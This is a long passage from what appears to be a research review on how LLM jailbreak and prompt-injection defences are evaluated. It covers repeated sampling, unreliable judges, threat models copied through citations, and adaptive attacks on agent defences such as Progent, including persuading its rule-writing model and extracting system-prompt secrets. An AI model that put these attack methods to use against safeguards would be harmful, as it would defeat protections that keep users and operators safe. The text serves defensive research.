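In another experiment, they sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without any jailbreak. At least one reply counted as a success for every request under the phrase list, and for half of them under Qwen3. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%. A fair test of an attack that makes 100 attempts would therefore compare it with sending the plain request 100 times, not once.

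### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a general condition for comparing two success rates. They treat each rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model. That threat model has to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and the conditions the attacker works under, including access and resources.

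The condition has two parts: conceptual coherence, which requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing, and measurement validity, which requires that each reported rate be a sound measurement of its probability. Chouldechova and colleagues compare a breach of conceptual coherence to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one, a comparison that would be unfair however many patients were added.

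Supporters of this view mainly cite a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. The new method collected 392 responses to each request, across 49 settings, and kept the one that scored highest. GCG got only one response per request. With 392 responses, a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once 98% of the time, so the two reported rates measure different things.

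To measure the settings' effect, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to every request under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose as randomness increased. Most of the method's apparent advantage thus came from sampling many varied responses, and little came from settings that made individual responses more dangerous.

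They found a similar effect with 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. They repeated each plain request 50 times on Llama 2, with high randomness, and succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best method in the original comparison had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

The requests themselves can make a measurement invalid. Plain requests from that collection succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time on a single try, depending on the model. The collection includes ordinary questions about dating apps and the business models of adult websites. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety, whatever the attacker does, and this also applies to the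 83% in their own test.

Even a judge with the same accuracy on two systems can make one look safer. Suppose that attacks really succeed half the time on both systems, and that the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On system A, it recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures. On system B, it recognises 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The expected success rates are

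A: 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 46%

B: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 60%.

Even when researchers use the same judge for both systems, they therefore need to know whether it makes the same kinds of mistake on each. Chouldechova and colleagues do not ask this of all attack research, because a single verified jailbreak is enough to prove that a weakness exists.

### How often judges are wrong

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) checked four automated judges against 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set, each labelled by three people. Precision is the share of a judge's reported successes that the human majority also called successes. Recall is the share of the human-labelled successes that the judge found. The last column, derived from Gao's figures, shows the attack success rate each judge would report on these responses.

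| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The result for identical responses could range from 3% to 53% depending on the judge. The test probably understates how accurate general-purpose models can be, because all three are small and Gao did not adapt the instructions to them. It may also overstate the classifier's accuracy, because HarmBench's developers made this collection to validate it. When Chao and colleagues tested the same classifier for JailbreakBench, it agreed with human experts on 78.3% of cases, compared with 90.1% in Gao's test. It misclassified 26.8% of the failures as successes, and many of these errors were on harmless examples that Chao and colleagues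 had deliberately included. A judge's accuracy on one set of responses therefore does not reliably predict its accuracy on another.

Gao suggests correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this lowers 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. But precision depends on how common real successes are. If a good defence reduced the true success rate to 3% and the classifier kept the same error rates, the measured rate would be about 18%, and the correction would lower it only to about 15%. The correction therefore works poorly for defences that stop nearly every attack, where it would matter most.

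Judges can also be biased toward particular attacks or models. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for some attacks and up to 24% for some models. They recommend that anyone proposing a new attack or defence check about 100 responses by hand.

A judge's mistakes add up when the attacker gets many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly reports success for 1% of failed responses, independently each time. With 50 attempts per request, it would report at least one false success for 39.5% of requests, even if no attack ever worked. An attack that makes many attempts therefore benefits from both real luck and the judge's errors.

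MLCommons published its judge's error rates, which few other benchmarks do for the responses they score. Nine people labelled an initial 40 responses, and one person labelled the remaining 819. By their labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of responses in any test, but in the benchmark it flagged only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without. The labelled responses must therefore have differed from those in the benchmark, so the judge's error rates on the benchmark are unknown. Maple and colleagues say that readers should not treat the absolute rates as precise. They rely on grades relative to a reference model, which cancel only the errors that affect all models equally.

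### What a shared attacker has to fix

Researchers can now put many attacks into one test with little effort. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 jailbreak papers into working code, in an average of 28 minutes per paper. Under each paper's own test conditions, the new versions differed from the published success rates by 5.7 percentage points on average. Differences above and below the published rates nearly cancelled out, leaving a mean difference of +0.26 points. That mean is slightly too favorable because the system made an extra repair attempt only when a result fell more than 10 points short. Still, most of these published results can be reproduced under the original test conditions.

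Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. Each attack kept the settings from its own paper, including its number of attempts. The results allow a fair comparison of the ten models against any one attack, but they are weaker evidence about which attack is best, because the top attack may have succeeded more often only because it had more attempts.

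To compare attacks or defences fairly, a shared test needs to fix four things:

- **Goal:** the requests and a definition of success, which must also say whether a useless answer counts.
- **Access:** what the attacker can see and change, including the system message and any filters around the model.
- **Attempts:** how many responses the attacker gets, how the attacker may divide them among separate searches, and how many of them must succeed. Plain requests need the same allowance.
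- **Judge:** one judge for every result, with error rates measured separately for each attack and each model.

A researcher who inherits only an attack's name, or only a set of requests, has fixed at most one of these. Reporting success at several attempt limits would also help, since one attack may have the higher success rate after five attempts and another after 50.

A test that fixes all four still ranks defences only against its own attacker. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) make a suitably limited claim for their test, which is run by the research organisation FAR.AI. They present its fixed set of known techniques as a minimum standard, so a model that fails is certainly behind the best current practice, but one that passes may still be insecure. They postpone attacks that adapt to the model under test until later versions, because these are often more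 complex and expensive.

In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of these techniques on leading models from four companies, with requests about cyberattacks and weapons that could cause mass casualties. They counted a combination as successful if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas. They found 63 successful combinations for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding each one cost about $58 on average for Grok and $278 for Gemini. When experts chose 500 combinations, the numbers rose to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, which left the two models in the same order. No combination succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in either test, so nobody can tell from these results which of those two would resist an adaptive attacker longer.

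## Whether citations carry the assumptions

All three views assume that LLM security papers take their threat models from one another. Some clearly do, as when Nguyen and colleagues reused 50 requests from the PAIR paper and said so. But two papers can also describe the same attacker independently. For example, two teams with small budgets may both choose an attacker with black-box access because it is the cheapest to simulate.

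How to improve the tests depends on the cause. If researchers copy what they cite, correcting a few heavily cited papers could improve many later ones. If they choose tests that are easy to run, somebody has to make stronger tests easy to run. If reviewers insist on familiar comparisons, conferences need to change their instructions to reviewers.

### Three explanations for a shared attacker

If copying is the cause, the attacker a paper assumes should resemble those in the papers it cites more than those in other papers of the same date on the same problem. The resemblance should extend to details that nobody would arrive at independently, including mistakes. For example, there are roughly 10^70 ways to choose 50 requests from the 520 in AdvBench, so two teams that use the same 50 did not both pick them by chance.

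If papers share assumptions because they are convenient, they should share the ones that save work, whether or not one paper cites the other. Many should also change their assumptions at about the same time, when a new tool makes a different attacker easier to study. They should rarely share details that save no work. Default settings are an exception, because everyone who downloads a public toolkit gets the same ones. A shared default is therefore weaker evidence of copying between papers than a shared selection of requests.

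Reviewers could also spread threat models, since a reviewer who demands a particular baseline may in effect demand the attacker usually assumed with it. In *Why Did You Not Compare With That?*, Bedi, Pandey and colleagues (2022) write that reviewers commonly criticise papers for omitting suitable baselines and often list the ones they want. They add that authors are often surprised because they have never come across the listed papers. Bedi, Pandey and colleagues made this remark while introducing a tool for finding baselines, and they did not count how often this happens or look at attackers.

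| | Copying | Convenience | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which papers are most alike | A paper and the ones it cites | Papers by teams with similar tools and budgets | Papers that went through similar reviews |
| Arbitrary details in common | Many, including errors | Few, apart from a toolkit's defaults | Those that come with the baseline a reviewer names |
| When attackers change | After a much-cited paper changes its own | After another test becomes cheaper | Between the preprint and the published version |

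These causes can work together. A researcher may copy for convenience, and a reviewer may ask for a baseline after seeing it in the same papers the authors read. Authors may also add a comparison because they expect reviewers to want it, in which case it would appear in both the preprint and the published version.

### What surveys of the field have counted

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, studied why researchers adopt some LLM safety benchmarks and not others. They collected 31 benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (false statements by a model), which they believed were all that appeared between November 2022 and 1 November 2024, and compared them with 382 other papers on the same subjects. Nobody keeps a record of which benchmarks researchers run, so Chu, Shen and colleagues used citation density as a proxy for adoption. Citation density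 is the average number of citations per day since release, excluding self-citations.

Benchmarks by prominent researchers tended to have higher citation densities. The team measured prominence by the highest h-index among a paper's authors, where an h-index of 40 means that someone has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each. This index had a rank correlation of 0.71 with citation density, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. Automated measures of code quality had no significant correlation with citation density.

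Two doctoral researchers also tried to run each benchmark's code, with a limit of four hours, and the team counted the better of their two results. They got code running for 68% of the 31 benchmarks, but for only 39% without modifying it. Benchmarks with runnable code had a significantly higher citation density than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004), as did benchmarks whose code ran unmodified (p = 0.005). Benchmarks whose code needed repairs did not differ significantly from those with no accessible code, but they also did not differ significantly from those whose code ran unmodified, so we can't conclude that the repairs put researchers off.

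The result for runnable code fits the convenience explanation. The result for prominence could mean that researchers follow famous names, and copying citations from one reference list to another would strengthen that effect. It could also mean that famous researchers build better benchmarks. Chu and colleagues report only correlations and say they can't separate reputation from quality.

Their data have other limits as evidence about inherited threat models. Thirteen of the 31 benchmarks concern hallucination, which usually involves no attacker, and the data stop before the 2025 retests. A citation may be only a passing mention. Most importantly, the team did not record what attacker each later paper assumed, so a benchmark could be popular for any of the three reasons.

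An update to OpenAI's software library had broken some of the benchmarks, and the two testers fixed them differently. One rewrote the outdated commands, while the other either added code to keep them working or changed the library itself. Six of the 27 repositories had faults of this kind. A citation can therefore mislead, because two papers that cite the same benchmark may have run slightly different tests without reporting the difference.

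Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted reuse on a much larger scale in *AgentExpt*, using software to extract the baselines and datasets from 108,825 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2015 and 2025. In recent years, more than 70% of the baselines in use had first appeared in an earlier year, and in some periods more than 85% had.

The reuse rate is weaker evidence of copying than it sounds, because a baseline is by definition an earlier method. If every 2025 paper used a different 2023 method as its baseline, the reuse rate would be 100% even though no two papers shared a baseline. The totals in *AgentExpt* average fewer than five papers per baseline, although a few baselines could account for much of the use. The ten conferences cover AI as a whole and include no security conference, and the data do not describe attackers.

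*AgentExpt* is also a tool for recommending baselines. Li and colleagues write that researchers typically choose baselines and datasets by looking at what a few closely related papers used. They offer no measurements to support this, but it describes the copying explanation fairly. Their tool learns from the same citation chains, so researchers who rely on it may inherit tests without reading the papers that introduced them.

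*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count of assumptions about attackers themselves. It reviews 86 papers on threats to AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act over several steps. Seventy-seven of the papers state what access the attacker has to the model. Of these, 51.9% assume black-box access, 27.3% require no access to the model, 15.6% assume white-box access and 5.2% fall between black-box and white-box.

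Shahriar and colleagues think this pattern "partly reflects what is convenient to study", because a black-box attack needs neither the model's weights nor special equipment. They suggest the same reason for why 56.8% of the attacks whose route they could identify go through ordinary conversation with the model. Testing that route requires no tools, stored memory or second agent.

The survey also points to a simpler explanation, that attackers are similar because the problem requires them. Researchers who study hidden triggers planted during training have to give the attacker some influence over training, and those who study messages between agents have to let the attacker reach the messages. Neither group needs to have copied these assumptions from earlier work. Shahriar and colleagues did not ask researchers about their reasons or trace their citations, so convenience remains a plausible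 interpretation of the counts.

By their count, the 86 papers used 124 benchmarks or datasets, and 93 of these appeared in only one paper each. This makes wholesale copying less likely, because researchers who simply took the test from a paper they cited would have produced more overlap. Some of the variety arises because 25 of the papers were written to measure weaknesses, and many of those introduced their own benchmark. Still, the count suggests that if agent researchers inherit assumptions about attackers, they often do so without inheriting the test cases.

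*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) examined whether researchers acknowledge the weaknesses of their methods, using 72 papers on LLMs from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine common pitfalls, such as letting a model label data without verifying the labels. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that were present or likely.

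Evertz and colleagues take this to mean that researchers don't recognise most of the pitfalls. That would fit the copying explanation, because someone who copies a method may never have thought about its faults. But researchers can also know about a fault and not mention it, to save space or avoid criticism. How often authors discussed a pitfall also varied. They discussed unverified labels in 60% of cases, but none discussed their failure to identify the exact model version they used.

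None of the nine pitfalls concerns assumptions about the attacker, and only about half of the papers deal with the security or safety of LLMs. The others use LLMs for tasks such as finding software faults. The 15.7% is therefore not an estimate of how many researchers justify their threat models.

The missing version numbers do affect inheritance, because a researcher who copies only a model's name may test a different model. Evertz and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks on each of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on one and 16.11% on the other.

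### Misprints as traces of copying

A repeated mistake is much better evidence of copying than a repeated good choice. In *Read before you cite!*, published in 2003, Simkin and Roychowdhury applied this idea to some 4,300 citations of a well-known 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of these, 196 gave a wrong volume, page or year, but they contained only 45 different errors, one of which appeared 78 times.

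Suppose that the 45 people who introduced the errors had all consulted the original, and that the other 151 copied an error from somebody else's reference list. Then the share of citers who consulted the original is

*R* ≈ *D*/*T* = 45/196 ≈ 23%,

where *D* is the number of different misprints and *T* is the total. This is too generous, because people can also introduce a new error while copying. The researchers therefore built a model in which each new citer finds the paper through an existing reference list. The citer checks the original with probability *R* and otherwise copies the reference, and in either case may add a new misprint. With *N* citations in all, the model gives

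*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*) ≈ 22%.

Simkin and Roychowdhury extended the study to 12 famous physics papers in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*. Their simple estimates of *R* for individual papers ranged from 12% to 58%. When they assumed the same *R* for all 12, the most likely value was around 20%. They concluded that people copy about 70–90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists, and repeated that estimate in *Theory of citing* (2011).

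Critics raised several objections, and Simkin and Roychowdhury tested some of them:

- **Some misprints are easier to make than others.** Even if one error had a chance of 1 in 50, it should have turned up about four times among the 196, not 78.
- **Authors repeat their own mistakes.** Allowing for this raised the simple estimate for the 1973 paper from 23% to 29%.
- **The citation database may have introduced errors.** The researchers looked up 88 of the misprinted citations, and 16 were correct in the original articles.
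- **People may read a paper and still copy its reference.** The researchers think this is uncommon, but concede that they can't rigorously prove it.

The last objection is the most serious. Someone may copy a page number to save typing without copying an idea. All 12 papers were also famous, and people may treat a famous paper differently from a recent one on a jailbreak defence.

Simkin and Roychowdhury describe an earlier study by Broadus that is closer to the problem of inheritance, because it traced an error from a known source. A renowned book had misquoted the title of a paper, and of 148 later papers that cited both, 34 (23%) repeated the mistake. That is far below 70–90%, but it leaves out anyone who copied the correct title from somewhere else.

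The same reasoning can also provide evidence against copying. *TERM* does not repeat the apparent misprint in the *AdaSteer* paper, so Dang and colleagues evidently did not copy that score from the printed table without checking it.

### How citations can create authority

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim made in many medical papers. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations among them, up to October 2007. He noted which papers contained relevant data and whether each citation supported the claim. A colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with data.

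Ten papers contained data that directly addressed the claim. Four supported it and six weakened or contradicted it, but the four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers. All four came from one laboratory. Two of the other six came from the same laboratory, and other researchers neglected those too, which suggests that they were responding to the findings rather than the laboratory.

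Most readers would have come across the claim in review articles. Greenberg counted every citation chain that could carry support for it from one paper to another, and 95% of them ran through four reviews by the same research group, none of which contained new data. By comparison, 8% ran through four papers chosen at random.

Some statements also became more certain as people cited them. One early paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it while stating without qualification that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations on this point, nine were to papers that contained nothing about timing.

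Greenberg suggests that the belief may have spread as an information cascade, in which people accept the prevailing view over what they know themselves. Repeating the accepted claim can help a researcher publish and win grants. Many researchers may not have known about the contrary data because the reviews did not mention it.

His study has limits, some of which he states. Another reader might classify some of the citations differently, and he did no experiments to test the claim. He also took a side in the dispute, publishing *Inclusion Body Myositis*, a review that criticised the amyloid theory, in the same year. Counts of chains exaggerate the scale because one citation of a well-connected review adds thousands of chains. The 94% to 6% split in direct citations is easier to interpret.

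Other medical research has found similar patterns. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* found that papers reporting harm from the chemical, which is used in plastics, were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that did not, and that authors' standing also made a difference. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports that surgeons who favoured removing secondary tumours from the lung mostly cited one another and rarely cited an article that questioned the operation. These studies also covered disputed subjects, where selective citation is perhaps most likely. Citations in general may be more accurate. *MyCites* describes a check of 306 citations in ecology, of which 7.2% gave no support at all to the statement they accompanied.

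Researchers choose the premises of a threat model, such as "the attacker has black-box access", so no experiment can refute them as it could a medical claim. But citations can make a premise look more settled than it is. The prompt injection papers that call very different attackers "standard" may have done this. Similarly, later papers credited the GCG paper with a cruder success criterion than its own. These examples show that the kind of distortion Greenberg described can occur in LLM security, but not how common it is.

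### An audit of attackers and citations

A search of the preprint site arXiv found no study that traces assumptions about attackers through the citations of LLM security papers. Researchers could do such a study with existing methods.

Researchers testing whether citations carry assumptions would start with a few hundred papers on defences. For each paper, they would record the attacker's goal, access and number of attempts, whether the attacker knows about the defence, and the requests and judge used in the evaluation. They would need to read the released code as well as the text, because many papers never describe an attacker. Two people should code each paper independently, without looking at its references. They should also record any stated reason for choosing that attacker. For instance, a 2026 malware paper keeps an older attacker and explains why, so they would count it as reuse but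 not as an inherited threat model.

The next step is to find out which references are baselines. Bedi and colleagues had two students do this by hand for 2,075 papers on language processing. Only 4,989 of the 56,052 references, about 9%, were baselines. The students agreed almost perfectly on the 125 papers they both read (a kappa of 0.913, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Experiment sections are not a reliable shortcut for finding baselines, since only 23% of the references in them were baselines. An audit that treated all references alike would mix a few likely sources with many more background papers.

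The researchers would then pair each paper A with a paper B that it uses as a baseline. For comparison, they would also pair A with a paper C that deals with the same task and came out in the same year as B, but that A does not cite. If citations carry assumptions, A's assumptions should resemble B's more than C's.

Arbitrary details would make it possible to trace copying between papers, as misprints did in physics. Possible tracers include the PAIR paper's selection of 50 requests and the exact list of refusal phrases, since two different lists are in circulation.

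The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison would work. Each column covers 200 pairs of papers, and each number is the count of pairs in which both papers have the feature.

| Feature in both papers (invented data) | Citing pairs | Non-citing pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | 120 (60%) | 110 (55%) | 5 points |
| Static tests only | 150 (75%) | 140 (70%) | 5 points |
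| The same 50 requests | 50 (25%) | 10 (5%) | 20 points |
| The same list of refusal phrases | 36 (18%) | 4 (2%) | 16 points |

In this invented case, papers are clearly more likely to share requests when one cites the other. If the pairs of papers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference would run from about 13 to 27 points. For static tests, the interval would run from about −4 to 14 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Most papers would use static tests whether or not they cited each other, which is more consistent with convenience than with copying.

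The tracers can also show whether papers that borrow material adopt its assumptions too. As an invented example, suppose that 45 (90%) of the 50 citing pairs with the same requests use only static tests, as do 105 (70%) of the other 150. Citing pairs without the tracer would then be no more alike than non-citing pairs. At a rate of 70%, 35 of the 50 tracer pairs would have used only static tests anyway, so copying would account for roughly 10 of the 150 citing pairs that use only static tests (45 + 105). Researchers would be copying requests quite often, but copying would explain little of the preference for weak attackers.

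Real data would be harder to interpret. Papers tend to cite similar work, so a citing pair may be alike without any copying. Matching by year and task reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Two papers that don't cite each other may also be alike because both copied from the same third paper, which would hide some of the copying. The researchers would need to look for common sources and note which toolkit each team used.

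Pairs of papers that share authors, such as the PAIR paper and *JailbreakBench*, also complicate the audit, because people who reuse their own requests are not copying someone else's. The audit should report these pairs separately, much as the physics study had to allow for authors who repeated their own misprints. One paper can also appear in many pairs, so the true uncertainty would be larger than in the invented example.

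To learn what reviewers did, the researchers would need more than the pairs. They could compare each preprint with its published version and, where a conference publishes its reviews, check whether a reviewer asked for the new baseline. They could also ask authors why they chose their attacker, though authors may not remember, or may give a better reason than the one they had at the time.

The study would take considerable work but would be feasible. Evertz and colleagues needed 15 people to judge nine pitfalls in 72 papers, and assumptions about the attacker are probably just as hard to classify. A pilot could postpone most of that work and search a few hundred papers and their code for the 50 requests and the two phrase lists. If pairs of papers linked by a citation were no more likely than other pairs to share these details, the case that papers copy from those they cite would be much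 weaker.

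## Whether weak tests survive after they have been exposed

Nasr and colleagues published their retest of 12 defences in October 2025, so researchers who tested a new defence a year later could have known that static tests, which use fixed attacks, give misleading results. The tests they chose help to show whether the field is locked in. If it is, researchers would admit that static tests are flawed but keep using them, and say that switching takes too many resources. If the field is changing slowly, adaptive tests should spread as better tools appear. Some researchers may also have switched at once while others kept using static tests, depending on what they wanted to show or the resources they had.

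### Defences that enforce rules outside the model

Some defences, such as Progent and CaMeL, use software outside the model to limit what it can do after an attacker has fooled it. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that researchers were repeating an old mistake with these defences. According to their abstract, each is "validated only on *static* benchmarks".

That claim is too sweeping, and the same abstract describes the paper's own experiment as an extension of adaptive tests by Progent's developers. Later, the paper claims only that most of the headline results come from static benchmarks, and it lists exceptions. *Progent* (2025) includes three adaptive attacks on the language model that updates its rules, with a simulated user who approves every update. These attacks succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two ways information could leak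 despite their defence, and the developers of FORGE and Conseca discussed attackers who plan around the rules.

Narisetty and colleagues also count *AgentDyn* (2026), which reran ten defences on harder, open-ended tasks. But its attack wraps each planted instruction in fixed text, so it is a new test of usefulness more than of security. With GPT-4o and no attack, an agent behind Progent completed 6.67% of the tasks, compared with 63.33% behind Prompt Sandwiching. Attacks succeeded 1.69% of the time against Progent and 31.17% against Prompt Sandwiching. An agent that completes so few tasks gives an attacker little to divert, so Progent's low attack success rate is weaker evidence of security than it appears.

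The narrower warning still applies, because these defences have not undergone a common, independent adaptive test like the one Nasr and colleagues ran. Narisetty and colleagues took a first step by testing Progent with an adaptive attack. A language model writes Progent's rules from the user's request and may loosen them during the task. The attack used one hand-written template meant to persuade that model to permit the attacker's action. They ran it on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using eight user tasks from each of three simulated applications. The table shows average attack success rates over three runs.

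| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace messages | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, which did worse on average than the standard one. This result partly reflects a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguised wording made the agent less likely to obey, and that this outweighed any benefit from the disguise. A real attacker could also use whichever text worked better in each application, which would give a mean of 4.8%, slightly above the 4.2% for the standard attack alone.

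The email and calendar tasks can't show whether Progent stops attacks, because no attack on them succeeded even without a defence. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks with the model's random sampling turned off, so they show that the result is repeatable but not that it would hold on other tasks. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and required about 15 times as many model calls.

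Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own tools on this kind of defence, but they call their result one small data point and say that an optimized attack, or one that uses only actions Progent already allows, could still succeed. Their test is evidence against assuming that every defence with good static scores will collapse, but it is much too small to show that this type of defence is secure.

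### What "adaptive" means in 2026

Other researchers made adaptive attackers a central part of their tests. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for web-browsing agents, mostly from injections found on live websites, and added a program that revises an injection when it fails. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained models to have the same internal state just before answering, whether a request is plain or disguised. They then trained an attacker against each defended model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared nine configurations of a chatbot that held secrets in its system message.

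These papers all call their attackers adaptive, but the attackers differ greatly. The table describes the attackers used against prompt-injection defences or browsing agents.

| Study | Attacker's goal | What the attacker knows or sees | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narisetty and colleagues | AgentDojo's harmful actions | How Progent works | One hand-written template |
| Chen and colleagues | A false answer or an unwanted action | The agent's run and which part of the goal failed | Up to 64 per task |
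| Shah and colleagues | One fixed word in the response | The model's responses, but not its internals | About 19,200 in preparation, then 8 per case |
| Deep and colleagues | Secrets in the system message | The chatbot's responses | Up to 5,000 |

In *BrowseSafe++*, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. After revision, they succeeded on 30.66% with Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% with GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% with the other five agents. With Claude Sonnet 5, revised injections succeeded in 40.57% of cases when the attacker only wanted to change the answer, but only 7.90% when the attacker wanted to change something in an application, such as a file or message.

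This attacker saw how the agent had worked through the task, which someone planting text on a web page would not normally see. The attacker also adapted mainly to the models themselves, since only one of the seven agents was tested with a separate detector as well. Although Chen and colleagues tested agents with an adaptive attacker, they compared detectors, including their own, on fixed pages.

Shah and colleagues compared their method with an older one that trains a model on its written output. On GPT-OSS-20B, the older method did better against fixed attacks but worse against adaptive ones. Fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against the older method and 29.6% against theirs, while adaptive attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against the older method and 37.0% against theirs. A developer who looked only at the fixed attacks would have chosen the defence that was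 weaker against adaptive attacks.

Those two pairs of figures come from different benchmarks with different goals, so adaptation may not explain the whole reversal. Shah and colleagues gave the adaptive attacker a new strategy but kept the goal from SecAlign's evaluation, which they say they followed strictly. That goal was to make the model print one fixed word, and Jia and colleagues had already shown that it can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

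Deep and colleagues gave their attacker an even older goal. The attacker is the chatbot's own user and wants to extract hidden text, much as in the 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro. The results depended heavily on the number of attempts. After 250 attempts, the attacker had fully compromised only the undefended chatbot, although most of the defended ones had begun to leak. With more attempts, five defences that relied on the prompt or on screening the user's input leaked all the secrets, the weakest after about 390 attempts and the strongest after about 2,770.

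The scoring program recorded no leaks when a filter checked the chatbot's output, with or without the other defences. The filter blocks any response that contains a piece of the system message, and the scoring program looks for the same kind of exact match. A response that conveyed a secret in altered form could therefore get past the filter without counting as a leak, so the perfect score is partly a result of the test's design. Most of Deep's team work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences, and the paper's abstract recommends those tools.

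The abstract also says that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but the result from combining all the defences except the output filter doesn't fit that summary well. In that test, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. A single secret was worth 0.30, so the attacker recovered at most the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions.

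"Adaptive" is thus starting to cover very different attackers, as "standard" did in the earlier papers on prompt injection, but these researchers describe what their attackers could do, so readers can compare them. The risk of confusion is greater when later papers cite a result as "robust to adaptive attacks" and leave out the budget, because one hand-written template would then look like the same test as 19,200 rounds of practice.

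### What it costs to change

Shah and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each combination of model and defence. For prompt injection alone, they tested five models, each without a defence and with two different ones, which required 15 attackers and about 288,000 practice attempts. Three people from two universities managed this using a small model as the attacker, so the work and computation required did not keep them from testing adaptively. But a static test with ready-made attacks needs none of this preparation.

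Limited resources more often affect how much researchers test, as in the smaller adaptive test by He and colleagues. Narisetty and colleagues left out AgentDojo's travel tasks because their small agent got stuck in very long loops. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), on combinations of jailbreak defences, reports results only for attackers who know the defence they face. It also identifies one defence that the researchers could not test adaptively within their budget. Without that disclosure, readers might mistake the missing attack for evidence of a strong defence.

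Using someone else's adaptive attacker takes skill too. Shah and colleagues based theirs on a published method called AutoInject, but struggled to reproduce its results in their setting. They replaced its examples with hand-written ones that succeeded 82–88% of the time on the same models. If they had kept the original examples, their defence might have looked stronger only because the attack worked badly. Researchers with no independent reason to expect an attack to succeed could easily miss this.

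Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that almost no adaptive attackers can be rerun on new models, because most teams withhold the code or attacking models for fear of misuse.

Older defences can also be hard to rerun. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) adapted MELON's code to a newer benchmark and replaced the Claude Opus model in another defence with GPT-5. It left CaMeL out of one comparison because making it fit would have required replacing the core of the defence. Anyone who moves to a new benchmark faces this work, whether the attacks are static or adaptive. These changes also make the new scores harder to compare with the old ones, since a defence with a different model may be stronger or weaker than the original.

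*DRIFT* (2025) proposes another defence that enforces rules on an agent's actions, and its evaluation reflects a wish for comparable results. Its developers compared it on AgentDojo with six earlier defences, four of which came with the benchmark, and used the same six when they added results on *AgentDyn*. Reusing them is a sensible way to see how harder tasks change the results, but it also shows how a benchmark's built-in defences can become the usual baselines. To make the comparison adaptive, the developers would have had to prepare attacks against all seven defences.

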